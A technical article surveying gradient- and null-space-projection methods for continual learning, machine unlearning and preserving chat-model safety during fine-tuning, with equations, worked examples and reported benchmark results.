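The penalty is zero when every column of the new matrix is perpendicular to every column of the old matrices. The constraint is soft, so some overlap can remain. Even with no overlap, the new adapter may still change the model's outputs on old inputs. The method assumes that an adapter's subspace captures the directions that matter for its task.

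The team tested O-LoRA on T5-large, an older language model, with five text classification tasks in sequence. Average final accuracy was 43.7% with one shared adapter, 66.4% with a new adapter per task and no penalty, and 75.8% with O-LoRA. Training on all five tasks together gave 80.0%. Using separate adapters added 22.7 points, and the penalty added another 9.4. With 15 tasks, the penalty raised accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%.

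The team also tested knowledge that the adapters did not explicitly protect. They trained LLaMA-7B, a language model that had already learned to follow instructions, on the five tasks. With ordinary LoRA, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 37.5% to 23.3%, which is no better than guessing. With O-LoRA, it fell to 33.6%. Limiting interference between tasks thus also preserved much of the model's general knowledge.

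### How the free directions run out

Each new task adds directions to the blocklist, and a layer has a finite number of them. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and each task adds 40 new input dimensions to the blocklist. After 12 tasks, the blocklist covers 480 dimensions and 32 remain free. Since each input dimension corresponds to 512 weight directions, the thirteenth task can use only 16,384 of the layer's 262,144 weight directions, or 6.25%. If it adds all 32 remaining dimensions to the blocklist, the fourteenth task cannot change the layer.

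How fast GPM's memory fills depends on how similar the tasks are. Saha and colleagues found that five unrelated image datasets filled 78% of the memory, while twenty tasks drawn from a single collection, miniImageNet, filled 76% in the same kind of network. They warned that no new learning is possible once the memory is full, and that hundreds of unrelated tasks would exceed a fixed network's capacity.

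*Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) measured the subspace still free for updates in image classifiers over up to 30 successive requests to remove something the network had learned. This subspace shrank steadily for about 15 requests, then levelled off near 23 dimensions. From then on, the network made little progress on new requests, but its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep did not drop until after about the 24th. A full blocklist can thus keep protecting old behaviour while preventing the model from learning anything new.

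Large pretrained models may have more room. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a vision-language model on ten varied tasks, and about 314 free directions remained even in the fullest layer. The paper treats the null space as a region of low energy, not a container that eventually fills up. A direction is free if its energy falls below a threshold, so the count depends on the threshold as well as on the number of tasks. Ten tasks are also too few to show what would happen after hundreds.

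### When tasks share inputs

A blocklist can prevent learning long before it is full. Suppose one task labels news articles by topic and the next labels the same articles by tone. Because the inputs are the same, the new gradient $\delta x^\top$ lies entirely in the protected subspace, and GPM removes all of it. The network can learn the second task only in parts that GPM does not constrain, such as a separate output layer. Hess and colleagues point out that orthogonal projection works poorly or fails when tasks' inputs overlap heavily.

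One remedy is to allow some movement in protected directions. Scaled gradient projection (SGP) gives each direction its own strength:

$$g \mapsto g - U\Lambda U^\top g$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, between 0 and 1, measure how much each direction matters to the old tasks. If the gradient is $(4, 4, 4)$ and the entries are 1, 0.5 and 0, the result is $(0, 2, 4)$. Trust region gradient projection (TRGP) instead selects the old tasks most closely related to the new one, then rescales the weights within their protected subspaces for the new task.

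Pham and colleagues compared these methods on three image benchmarks. Each cell in the table below gives the average final accuracy and, in brackets, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network first learned them.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Five datasets, 5 tasks | miniImageNet, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 71.6% (−0.3) | 90.6% (−1.2) | 63.6% (−1.4) |
| SGP | 76.0% (−1.2) | 90.5% (−1.8) | 64.5% (−0.5) |
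| TRGP | 75.2% (+0.1) | 92.8% (−0.1) | 62.7% (−1.2) |
| NESS | 72.5% (0.0) | 90.2% (−0.6) | 63.7% (+0.4) |

On CIFAR-100, SGP gained more than four points of accuracy over GPM but had slightly more forgetting, and TRGP gained almost as much with no forgetting. On miniImageNet, accuracy varied by about two points between runs for GPM, SGP and TRGP, so the differences between the methods mean little. Relaxing the constraint can therefore help considerably, but not on every sequence of tasks.

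*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares each new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and finds the closest match. If the two point in sufficiently similar directions, the method applies the update unchanged. It projects the update at intermediate similarity and discards it at low similarity. On a version of MNIST split into five tasks, the method averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for orthogonal gradient descent and 75.7% for ordinary training. Orthogonal gradient descent retained 99.9% accuracy on the first task but reached only 42.7% on the last. The new method also used 90% less memory. However, it can accept a gradient that agrees with one stored gradient but opposes another.

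### Safety training as the new task

Safety training can cause forgetting. Developers often find that a model becomes less capable as it learns to refuse harmful requests, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats safety as the new task and general ability as the old one. Its method, OGPSA, computes the gradient of the loss on a small set of general examples and removes the component along that direction from every safety gradient. The main version blocks only two directions, one from examples of helpful answers and one from examples of truthful answers. It recomputes both every few steps because the weights keep changing.

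The team fine-tuned two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on 10,000 safety examples. They trained each model first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 64.3% to 51.9%, while OGPSA kept it at 64.0%. Llama's score fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with ordinary training and to 57.7% with OGPSA.

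OGPSA's effect on safety differed between the models. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, it raised Qwen's score from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered Llama's from 99.9% to 94.5%. It also lowered Llama's safety score on WildChat, a set of real conversations, from 59.4% to 45.8%, still far above the 15.8% Llama scored before safety training.

The paper's headline measure, the average percentage change across ten benchmarks, makes the benefit look broader than it was. OGPSA raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. One of the ten benchmarks is SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Both models originally answered under 4% of them correctly, so tiny changes in score become large percentage changes. Qwen scored 0.5% on SimpleQA after ordinary training and 3.0% with OGPSA, and that difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which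 its average rose. For Llama, SimpleQA contributed 15.8 points to a total rise of 13.2, so the other nine benchmarks together lowered the average slightly.

In further tests on Qwen, using only the paired answers, the protection depended on which directions were blocked. Blocking only the helpfulness direction left SimpleQA at 1.9%, compared with 1.6% for no protection. Blocking only the truthfulness direction raised it to 3.2% but lowered IFEval from 63.2% to 61.7%. With both blocked, the scores were 3.4% and 63.4%. When the team measured the directions only once instead of recomputing them, SimpleQA fell to 1.5%, so the protection for factual answers disappeared.

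OGPSA lengthens training, but by less than mixing in general data does. Training on model answers took 1 hour 49 minutes with neither method, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in.

### What carries over to protecting safety

The same algebra can protect safety behaviour. *SafeAnchor* (2026) estimates which LoRA directions matter to safety and projects updates away from them as the model learns successive specialist fields. It also retrains on safety examples if tests show a decline in safety. Null-space safety methods protect a layer's outputs on chosen prompts.

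Protecting safe behaviour differs from protecting an old task mainly in what researchers can sample. An old task in continual learning has a dataset, and new test questions resemble the old training examples. A developer can collect harmful requests and protect the model's refusals in the same way. But safe behaviour also includes not deceiving users, not sabotaging work and not causing harms that nobody has thought to test for. No dataset represents all of this, and the null-space derivation guarantees unchanged outputs only on inputs in the protected span.

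Collecting more examples helps only up to a point, because broader protection leaves less room to learn. In a language model, every word or word fragment gives each layer another input vector. A layer with 4,096 inputs has no free directions left once the protected examples include 4,096 independent vectors, which about 3,000 words of varied text could provide. GPM avoids this by protecting only the directions with the most energy. But behaviour that is rare in the sample contributes little energy, so the directions it depends on may be the first to lose protection, even if a failure there would be severe.

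## Projection in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while trying to preserve the rest. A company may have to delete one person's data, or a developer may want a model to lose knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Retraining without the unwanted material would work but is too expensive for a large model, so most methods update the trained model instead. These updates can damage other knowledge, as they can in continual learning, and many unlearning methods use the same kind of blocklist to prevent this.

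### Forget sets, retain sets and gradient ascent

The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Ideally, the model would end up behaving as if it had never seen the forget set. Checking this requires retraining, so Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, instead use the model's accuracy on unseen images as the target for its accuracy on the forget set. One of their image classifiers recognised 94% of its training images but only 81% of unseen images, so they stopped unlearning once its accuracy on the forget set had fallen to about 81%.

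The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the forget set:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, g_f$$

Here $g_f$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set. The step has the opposite sign to ordinary training, so it raises the retain loss whenever $g_f$ points in broadly the same direction as $g_r$, the gradient on the retain set. This happens often, because a model uses many of the same features for both sets. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the gradients for golden retrievers and Labradors in an image generator, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Ascent also has no natural stopping point, since the loss keeps growing as the probability of the right answer approaches zero.

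Unlearning by gradient ascent can severely damage a model. Mandal and Gottwald used it to make a small generator of handwritten digits forget the digit 1. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones, rose from 20.7 to 612. Alternating ascent on the forget set with ordinary descent on the retain set still raised it to 267. On a generator of faces, both methods produced blank white images.

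Gradient ascent damages some models less than others. When Shamsian and colleagues used it to remove 5,000 random training images from two classifiers, accuracy on unseen images fell from 81.1% to 21.1% in one but only from 69.8% to 62.5% in the other.

### Projecting away from each retained example

OrthoGrad, proposed by Shamsian and colleagues, removes the part of the forgetting update that would affect retained examples. At each step, it draws one batch from the forget set and one from the retain set, then computes the average gradient of the forget batch, $g_u$, and a separate gradient for each example in the retain batch. It then projects $g_u$ to get $g_u^\perp$, which is orthogonal to all the retain gradients. Orthogonal gradient descent uses the same kind of projection, but OrthoGrad computes new gradients at every step. The full method trains only LoRA weights and also descends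 on the average retain gradient $\bar g_r$, so each step subtracts a multiple of $\alpha \bar g_r - (1-\alpha) g_u^\perp$.

Earlier methods projected away from the average retain gradient alone, which can still harm individual examples. Suppose two retained examples have gradients $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(-1, 1, 0)$, and the unlearning update is $(1, 1, 1)$. The average gradient is $(0, 0.5, 0)$, so projecting away from it leaves $(1, 0, 1)$. To first order, this update raises the first example's loss and lowers the second's by the same amount, so the average loss doesn't change. Projecting away from both gradients leaves $(0, 0, 1)$, which changes neither example's loss to first order.

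Shamsian and colleagues tested the difference on Whisper-Tiny, a speech recognition model, which they trained to stop transcribing one speaker. The retain set was 10% of the recordings from the other speakers. The table shows the share of words the model got wrong, averaged over five choices of speaker, with the standard deviation in brackets. The original model got 11.1% of words wrong on the general test set and 10.1% on new recordings of the chosen speakers.

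| Projection | General test set | New recordings of the forgotten speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the average gradient | 29.4% (14.1) | 64.3% (35.5) |
| Away from each gradient | 26.9% (0.6) | 96.4% (7.0) |
| Average gradient, LoRA only | 41.2% (25.7) | 63.3% (35.4) |
| Each gradient, LoRA only | 16.4% (0.3) | 81.2% (24.0) |
| Full OrthoGrad | 14.0% (0.6) | 98.5% (3.3) |

Without LoRA, per-example projection barely improved the average result on the general test set but made results far more consistent across speakers. Projection away from the average gradient worked for some speakers and failed badly for others. Restricting training to LoRA weights helped only when combined with per-example projection.

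The separate gradients take extra time and memory. Removing 5,000 images from the larger classifier took 44 minutes with OrthoGrad, compared with 18 minutes with a method that uses averaged gradients. Each projection also covers only the current retain batch, so other retained examples are protected at that step only if their gradients lie in the same subspace as the batch's gradients.

### The harm that projection leaves

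Even a perfect list of retain gradients would not prevent all harm, because the loss curves. Let $v$ be the projected gradient and $K$ the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss $L_r$, which describes its curvature. Subtracting $\eta v$ from the weights gives

$$L_r(\theta - \eta v) \approx L_r(\theta) - \eta\, g_r \cdot v + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, v^\top K v$$

Projection makes the middle term zero and leaves

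$$\Delta L_r \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, v^\top K v \;\leq\; \frac{c\,\eta^2}{2}\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $c$ is the largest curvature in any direction. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their geometric-disentanglement unlearning (GU). The remaining harm therefore scales with the curvature and with the square of the step size. If $v$ has length 1 and the curvature along it is 10, a step of size 0.1 raises the retain loss by about 0.05 and a step of size 0.01 raises it by about 0.0005. Covering the same distance takes ten of the smaller steps, which add up to 0.005, provided that the method recomputes the retain gradients each time. Smaller steps thus reduce the total harm, although what remains can still build up over a long run.

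Ordinary descent on the retain set can offset this harm. Its benefit is proportional to $\eta$ and the harm to $\eta^2$, so a small enough step lowers the retain loss overall.

### Matching the projection to the optimizer

GU's projection accounts for the way Adam rescales each step, unlike OrthoGrad's. GU can be added to most existing unlearning objectives because it changes only the objective's gradient.

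GU also uses little enough extra time and memory to be practical for language models. It stores a few blocked directions for each weight matrix in the last layers, rather than a gradient for every retained example, and updates them occasionally. Zhou and colleagues measured less than 3% extra time and less than 5% extra memory. The directions come from the gradient of a loss that measures how far the model's output probabilities on retained text have moved from the original model's. This gradient is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, so GU has no directions to block until those probabilities have changed.

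The team tested GU on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on all the authors, then made it forget 5% of them. Extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1, measures how easily the model reproduces the answers. Before unlearning, it was 0.89 for the authors to be forgotten and 0.85 for the rest. SimNPO, a leading unlearning objective, lowered these scores to 0.25 and 0.61. Adding GU gave 0.11 and 0.80, so it improved both forgetting and retention. But with NPO, a related objective, GU lowered the score for retained authors from 0.15 to 0.13 and a measure of general usefulness from 0.48 to 0.43.

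Projection can also preserve the knowledge that unlearning is supposed to remove. Zhou and colleagues tried to make another model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, which they tested with four-choice questions. The model originally answered 44.5% of these correctly, and 58.5% of the general questions in MMLU. An objective called WGA lowered both scores to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, so the model lost its general knowledge too. With GU, the MMLU score stayed at 55.0%, but the hazardous score was 38.2%, so most of the unwanted knowledge survived.

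### Making the gradients perpendicular

UNO (unlearning via orthogonalization) changes the weights until the forget and retain gradients are closer to perpendicular. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{UNO}} = L_r + \beta \cos^2\vartheta$$

Here $\vartheta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is largest when they are parallel and zero when they are perpendicular. UNO trains on the retain set and moves towards weights where this training no longer reinforces the forget set. It does not use gradient ascent on the forget loss. It is neither a blocklist nor an allowlist, because it blocks no part of the update.

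The penalty depends on gradients, so its own gradient involves second derivatives. Software can compute the products it needs without storing the full matrix of second derivatives, but each step still takes longer. On the digit generator, an UNO step took about three times as long as a step of gradient surgery, which here means training on the retain set with the forget direction removed from each gradient. UNO still brought the share of 1s below 2% sooner, in 0.055 seconds compared with 1.016 seconds for surgery. The image quality score was 21.8 with UNO and 23.0 with surgery, both close to the original 20.7.

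Mandal and Gottwald also trained a face generator to stop producing men. UNO reached the 2% target within five steps, while surgery was still at about 4% after 659 steps. On dog breeds, the penalty shrank to a hundredth of the main loss after three steps even though the gradients never became fully perpendicular, so partial separation was apparently enough. Mandal and Gottwald attribute UNO's speed to the extra information about curvature, but do not isolate that effect. UNO-S, a variant that alternates UNO steps with surgery, was even faster on digits and faces.

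### An allowlist over single weights

Disruption masking works as an allowlist. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, introduced it as a rule that changes a weight only if the unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign there:

$$g_i^{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} g_i^{\text{unlearn}} & \text{if } \operatorname{sign}(g_i^{\text{unlearn}}) = \operatorname{sign}(g_i^{\text{retain}}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

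Training minimizes both a forgetting loss and a retention loss, so when their gradients have the same sign at a weight, the same small change to that weight improves both forgetting and retention. When the signs differ, the weight stays fixed. In effect, the method freezes a list of weights that changes at every step.

Disruption masking is stricter than the half-space rule, which depends only on the overall agreement between two gradients. Suppose the unlearning gradient is $(4, -3)$ and the retain gradient is $(1, 1)$. Their dot product is $4 - 3 = 1$, so the half-space rule permits the whole step. Disruption masking permits only $(4, 0)$, because changing the second weight would harm retention. It also blocks a weight whose retain gradient is exactly zero, whereas a blocklist of retain gradients would let that weight change. Few gradients are exactly zero, and random variation between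 batches could determine many of their signs. Sondej and colleagues therefore use a running average of retain gradients.

Zhou and colleagues offer an optional rule for GU that appears to get this sign backwards. It restores part of the blocked component where the forget and retain gradients have opposite signs. This is meant to lower the retain loss, but training subtracts both gradients, so the restored part would raise it.

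MUDMAN combines masking with two other techniques. It trains a copy of the model on the forget set and takes the unlearning gradient from that copy, where the unwanted knowledge is active and easier to locate. It also scales each unlearning gradient to a fixed length, so forgetting does not slow as the gradients shrink. Later training can restore knowledge that unlearning removed, so the team scored every method after a fixed period of retraining on the forget set.

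The MUDMAN experiments used three language models with between 14 million and about 1 billion weights. In one task, the models had to forget how to write Python while still predicting Wikipedia text. In another, they had to forget hazardous biology while losing at most one percentage point on a version of MMLU without its biology and health questions. The settings for each method were tuned over hundreds of trials. MUDMAN outperformed TAR, an earlier method, by 40%, and removing MUDMAN's parts one at a time showed that masking accounted for most of the gain. The comparison used a simplified TAR without its first stage, so the full method might do better.

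A list of individual weights describes knowledge only crudely, because one weight usually contributes to many things. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), a follow-up to MUDMAN, reports that selecting individual elements could not cleanly separate the knowledge to remove from the rest. It therefore replaced the allowlist of weights with a blocklist of directions. The new method finds patterns of activity that are common across many texts and projects them out of the update, which worked much better.

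### Repeated requests

Deletion requests can arrive throughout a model's use, and each new round of unlearning can disturb the earlier ones. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal et al., 2026) addresses this by adding every completed forget set to a blocklist. Its method, continual orthogonal projection (COP), applies gradient projection memory to the layer inputs from those forget sets, so it protects earlier forgetting instead of earlier learning. COP also projects the retain gradient, since ordinary training on the retain set could bring deleted material back. It also prevents later updates from moving further along directions where the model has already forgotten enough, because those updates would damage general ability for no benefit.

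As with gradient projection memory, the model's output on an example stays exactly the same if the blocklist covers all of the example's layer inputs, Adam's final step is projected, and all weights that the projection does not cover are frozen. The experiments met neither of the last two conditions and kept at most 256 directions per request in each layer, so the protection was approximate.

Belieni and colleagues split ten TOFU authors into five successive unlearning requests for Llama-3.2-1B. Five rounds of gradient ascent lowered the model's general usefulness score from 0.60 to 0.16 without COP, but only to 0.46 with it. Exact memorization of the forgotten answers fell from 0.97 to 0.30 without COP and to 0.63 with it, mainly because plain ascent had badly damaged the model. With NPO, adding COP raised usefulness from 0.50 to 0.53 and lowered memorization from 0.63 to 0.56. A larger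 model with 3 billion weights also stayed more useful with NPO and COP than with NPO alone, but it reproduced more of the forgotten answers.

The team ran each method only once and did not test whether retraining brings back the deleted material. A layer with 2,048 inputs could also run out of free directions after eight requests if each request added the full 256 directions.

### Behaviour in neither set

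The projections protect only what the retain set represents. Nothing in the objective preserves a behaviour that appears in neither the retain set nor the forget set, so the behaviour survives only if the update happens not to affect it or if it depends on the same directions as the retained examples.

OrthoGrad preserved accuracy on unseen images better when the retain set came from the classifier's own training data. In that case, Shamsian and colleagues found that accuracy fell only from 81.1% to 78.2%. They also tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using a retain set of pictures from another source in the same classes. Accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 82.0% to 68.4%, a drop that a developer checking only the retain set would have missed, because accuracy there rose from 49.5% to 61.7%.

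Some changes don't show up in accuracy. After Mandal and Gottwald removed male faces, the remaining faces had broader smiles and more eye make-up. When they trained another generator to produce Labradors in place of golden retrievers, using data from only those two classes, images of other things also changed noticeably but stayed recognisable.

*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for cases where there is no retain data. It creates stand-ins by slightly altering forget images until the model assigns them to a different class, then blocks weight updates along the directions in which these images activate each layer. On CIFAR-10, the full method lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 64.0% to 1.4% and raised accuracy on the other classes from 83.8% to 85.5%. The team credits the gain on the other classes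 to a separate step that chooses new labels for the forget images so that unlearning helps them. The method needs a fixed list of classes, which a language model does not have.

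## Removing harmful directions during safety-preserving fine-tuning

Safety-preserving fine-tuning means training a chat model on a new task while keeping its refusal of harmful requests. Most research on it assumes that a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data and then runs the result for that customer. The data may contain harmful examples, by accident or on purpose, and the company has a small set of trusted safety examples. Blocklist methods for this setting differ mainly in how they build the list. Some use the gradients of safety examples, some use the inputs that harmful prompts produce at each layer, and one uses the model's training history.

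Most of the experiments below report a harmful score, the percentage of replies to harmful prompts that a classifier labels unsafe. The usual tasks are SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive), AG News (sorting news by topic) and GSM8K (school math problems).

### Removing what opposes a safety gradient

SafeGrad applies the half-space rule to safety. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at every step, $g_{\text{user}}$ from a batch of the customer's data and $g_{\text{align}}$ from a batch of safety examples. SafeGrad corrects $g_{\text{user}}$ only when the two conflict, then adds the safety gradient:

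$$g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}$$

Here $g'_{\text{user}}$ is the customer's gradient after any correction, and $\rho$ is normally 1. SafeGrad also trains the model on safety at every step, so it is not a pure blocklist. It is roughly the reverse of OGPSA, which Sun and colleagues used to protect general ability during safety training.

The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved from those of the original model. Each example carries more information than with an ordinary loss because the KL loss uses the probabilities of every possible next word, not just those of the exact words in a stored refusal. With only ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the ordinary loss. As with GU in unlearning, the gradient of the KL loss starts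 at zero, so SafeGrad blocks nothing until the model has moved a little.

The main experiments fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 SST-2 examples, of which between 5% and 25% were harmful. SafeGrad used 100 safety examples. With 25% harmful data, the harmful score was 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.2% after SafeGrad, while task accuracy was 94.0% and 93.9%. Mixing the safety examples into the customer's data, without any projection, gave a harmful score of 37.5%. Averaged over all the harmful shares, SafeGrad also reduced the score from 53.1% to 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 45.5% to 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. With SafeGrad, Gemma's average task accuracy rose from 60.0% to 66.2% on GSM8K but fell from 86.7% to 85.9% on AG News.

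It is less clear how much of this protection comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients as 0.02 with harmless data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with entirely harmful data. Removing a component reduces the gradient's squared norm by a fraction equal to the square of the cosine, so the projection removes about 0.25% with 25% harmful data and 2.6% with entirely harmful data. Such a small component can still matter if it points the same way at every step, because it accumulates while other parts of the gradient partly cancel out. But the added safety gradient may also account for much of the protection.

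With 20% harmful data, SafeGrad with the ordinary safety loss scored 11.7%, while mixing in safety examples scored 32.7%. This suggests that the projection helps, but SafeGrad also gave the safety examples more weight by using a full batch of them at every step. A cleaner test would have used the KL loss without the projection, but none of the main experiments did.

SafeGrad also used more graphics memory than ordinary fine-tuning, at 27.7 gigabyte-hours compared with 7.3, largely because it has to run the original model as well. The version with the ordinary safety loss used 14.4 gigabyte-hours.

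### One safety example

SafeGrad computes a new safety gradient at every step. Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, needs only one safety example to estimate the dominant safety direction. They found that in aligned models, safety gradients lie in a subspace with few dimensions while task gradients spread over many, and that the two subspaces often oppose each other. SPF therefore removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with the safety subspace. They report that SPF preserved task performance and recovered nearly all of the original safety, even when the training data was deliberately harmful.

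*Safety at One Shot* (2026) supports the third finding. It compares the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient from a batch of safety examples, and finds that the two span very similar subspaces in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen models.

A single example can supply more than one direction. For one weight matrix, its gradient is a sum over the words of the text:

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$$

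where $x_t$ and $\delta_t$ are the layer's input and output gradient at word $t$. A text of 40 words can therefore contribute up to 40 separate patterns, and a singular value decomposition picks out the strongest. This also means that any short text has a gradient with few dimensions, so the more informative result is that different safety examples share the same ones. They probably do so because refusals resemble one another. One refusal may represent other refusals well and still reveal little about honesty or sabotage.

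The second finding seems to conflict with SafeGrad's measurements, in which harmless task data hardly opposed the safety gradient. Both could be true, because the cosine between two gradients over all the weights can be near zero even if they clearly oppose each other within a small subspace. An average near zero can also include many steps with negative values. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the customer's gradient opposed the safety gradient in a large fraction of steps.

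### Choosing what to correct

Unlike SafeGrad, NeuronGuard handles a conflict by picking one of the two gradients at random and correcting it, to avoid consistently favoring one objective. This weakens the protection. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the customer's gradient is $(-2, 3)$. Correcting the customer's gradient gives $(0, 3)$, and adding the safety gradient gives $(1, 3)$, a step that lowers the safety loss. Correcting the safety gradient gives about $(0.69, 0.46)$, and adding the customer's gradient gives $(-1.31, 3.46)$. Training subtracts this sum from the weights, so the safety loss rises. In this example, about half of the conflicting steps would make the model less safe.

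*ASCENT* (2026) makes the test finer by checking each safety direction separately. It starts from the task update $\Delta W_{\text{task}}$ and a set of perpendicular safety patterns, and looks for the update $\Delta W$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta W - \Delta W_{\text{task}} \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i [-w_i z_i]_+^2$$

Here $z_i$ is how far the new update moves along pattern $i$, and the sign of $w_i$ marks which way is safe. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so only movement in the unsafe direction costs anything. If the original update moved a distance $c_i$ along the pattern, the solution is

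$$z_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } w_i c_i \geq 0 \\ \dfrac{c_i}{1 + \lambda w_i^2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Everything outside the safety patterns stays the same. With $\lambda = 3$ and $w_i = 1$, a movement of $+2$ remains $+2$, while $-2$ shrinks to $-0.5$. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty approaches a hard block on negative movement only.

Testing each safety pattern separately can catch damage that a single dot product misses. Suppose an update moves $+3$ along one safety pattern and $-2$ along another of equal weight. The total is $+1$, so SafeGrad's rule would permit the whole update. ASCENT would keep the $+3$ and shrink the $-2$. This is better if the two patterns support different kinds of safe behaviour, because an improvement in one may not make up for damage to the other.

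### A fixed subspace over several domains

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, but a conflict test removes little from those updates. *SafeAnchor*, which trains a model on one specialist field after another, therefore blocks updates along its safety directions at every step, whether or not the gradients conflict.

The method begins with 500 examples, some of them harmful prompts with refusals and others ordinary prompts with helpful answers. For each LoRA layer, it computes the gradient of the log-probability of every answer and forms the Fisher information matrix

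$$F = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{(x,y)} \nabla \log p(y|x)\, \nabla \log p(y|x)^\top$$

The leading eigenvectors of $F$ are the directions in which small changes most affect these answers. SafeAnchor blocks enough of them to cover 90% of their total effect. With 500 examples, it blocks at most 500 directions, or 0.4% of the 131,072 parameters in a rank-16 LoRA adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. SafeAnchor relaxes the block in layers where $F$ is small and updates the list after each field.

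The first list probably contains no directions in $A$, because LoRA usually starts with $B$ at zero, which makes the gradient for $A$ zero too. Training on the first field could then change $A$ freely. SafeAnchor also passes its projected gradients to AdamW, as SafeGrad does, so the optimizer can reintroduce some of the blocked movement.

In addition to the projection, the method uses a KL loss to keep the model's answers on the safety examples close to those it gave before training on the current field. After training on each field, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate is more than 5% below its original value, it retrains the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and task data. This retraining happened after 3 of the 15 rounds of training.

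In the experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples each of medicine, law and programming, in that order. The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, so higher is better.

| Method | Safety score | Score in the three fields |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
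| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The methods ranked in the same order on Mistral-7B, where the safety score was 39.2 with ordinary LoRA, 63.8 with SafeGrad and 82.6 with SafeAnchor. Each step took about 18% longer than in ordinary training.

SafeGrad did much worse here than in its own experiments, and barely better than mixing in safety data. This is probably in part because the training data for these fields contained no deliberately harmful examples, so the customer's gradient rarely opposed the safety gradient strongly enough for the projection to remove much. The score also covers truthfulness and bias, which refusal examples may not protect. SafeAnchor's lead over SafeGrad comes from the fixed subspace, the KL loss and the retraining together, so the projection explains only part of it.

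### Protecting the response to harmful prompts

GuardSpace builds its list from layer inputs instead of gradients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, run harmful prompts through the original model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $X$. They then compute $C = XX^\top$ and its eigenvectors. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which none of the recorded inputs has any component. These eigenvectors form the columns of $\hat Q$, and the projector is

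$$P = \hat Q \hat Q^\top$$

GuardSpace places this projector inside the LoRA adapter, so a layer's output becomes

$$(W' + BAP)x$$

where $W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. For a recorded input, $Px = 0$, and the adapter adds nothing whatever values $A$ and $B$ take. This is the null-space argument behind gradient projection memory, applied to refusals instead of an old task. As in NESS, the constraint is part of the layer, so Adam cannot undo it.

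Like other null-space methods, GuardSpace is a blocklist. The paper measures which input directions harmful prompts use, but does not test whether changes in the remaining directions are safe.

GuardSpace also chooses the adapter's initial weights. It multiplies each weight matrix by $C$, which emphasises the parts that respond strongly to harmful prompts, and applies a singular value decomposition to the result. The 128 weakest components become the initial adapter, and the rest stay frozen. GuardSpace also adjusts $W'$ so that the model's outputs are unchanged when training begins.

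The projector does most of the work. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, with these results:

| Version | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Special starting point only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Projector only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Full GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

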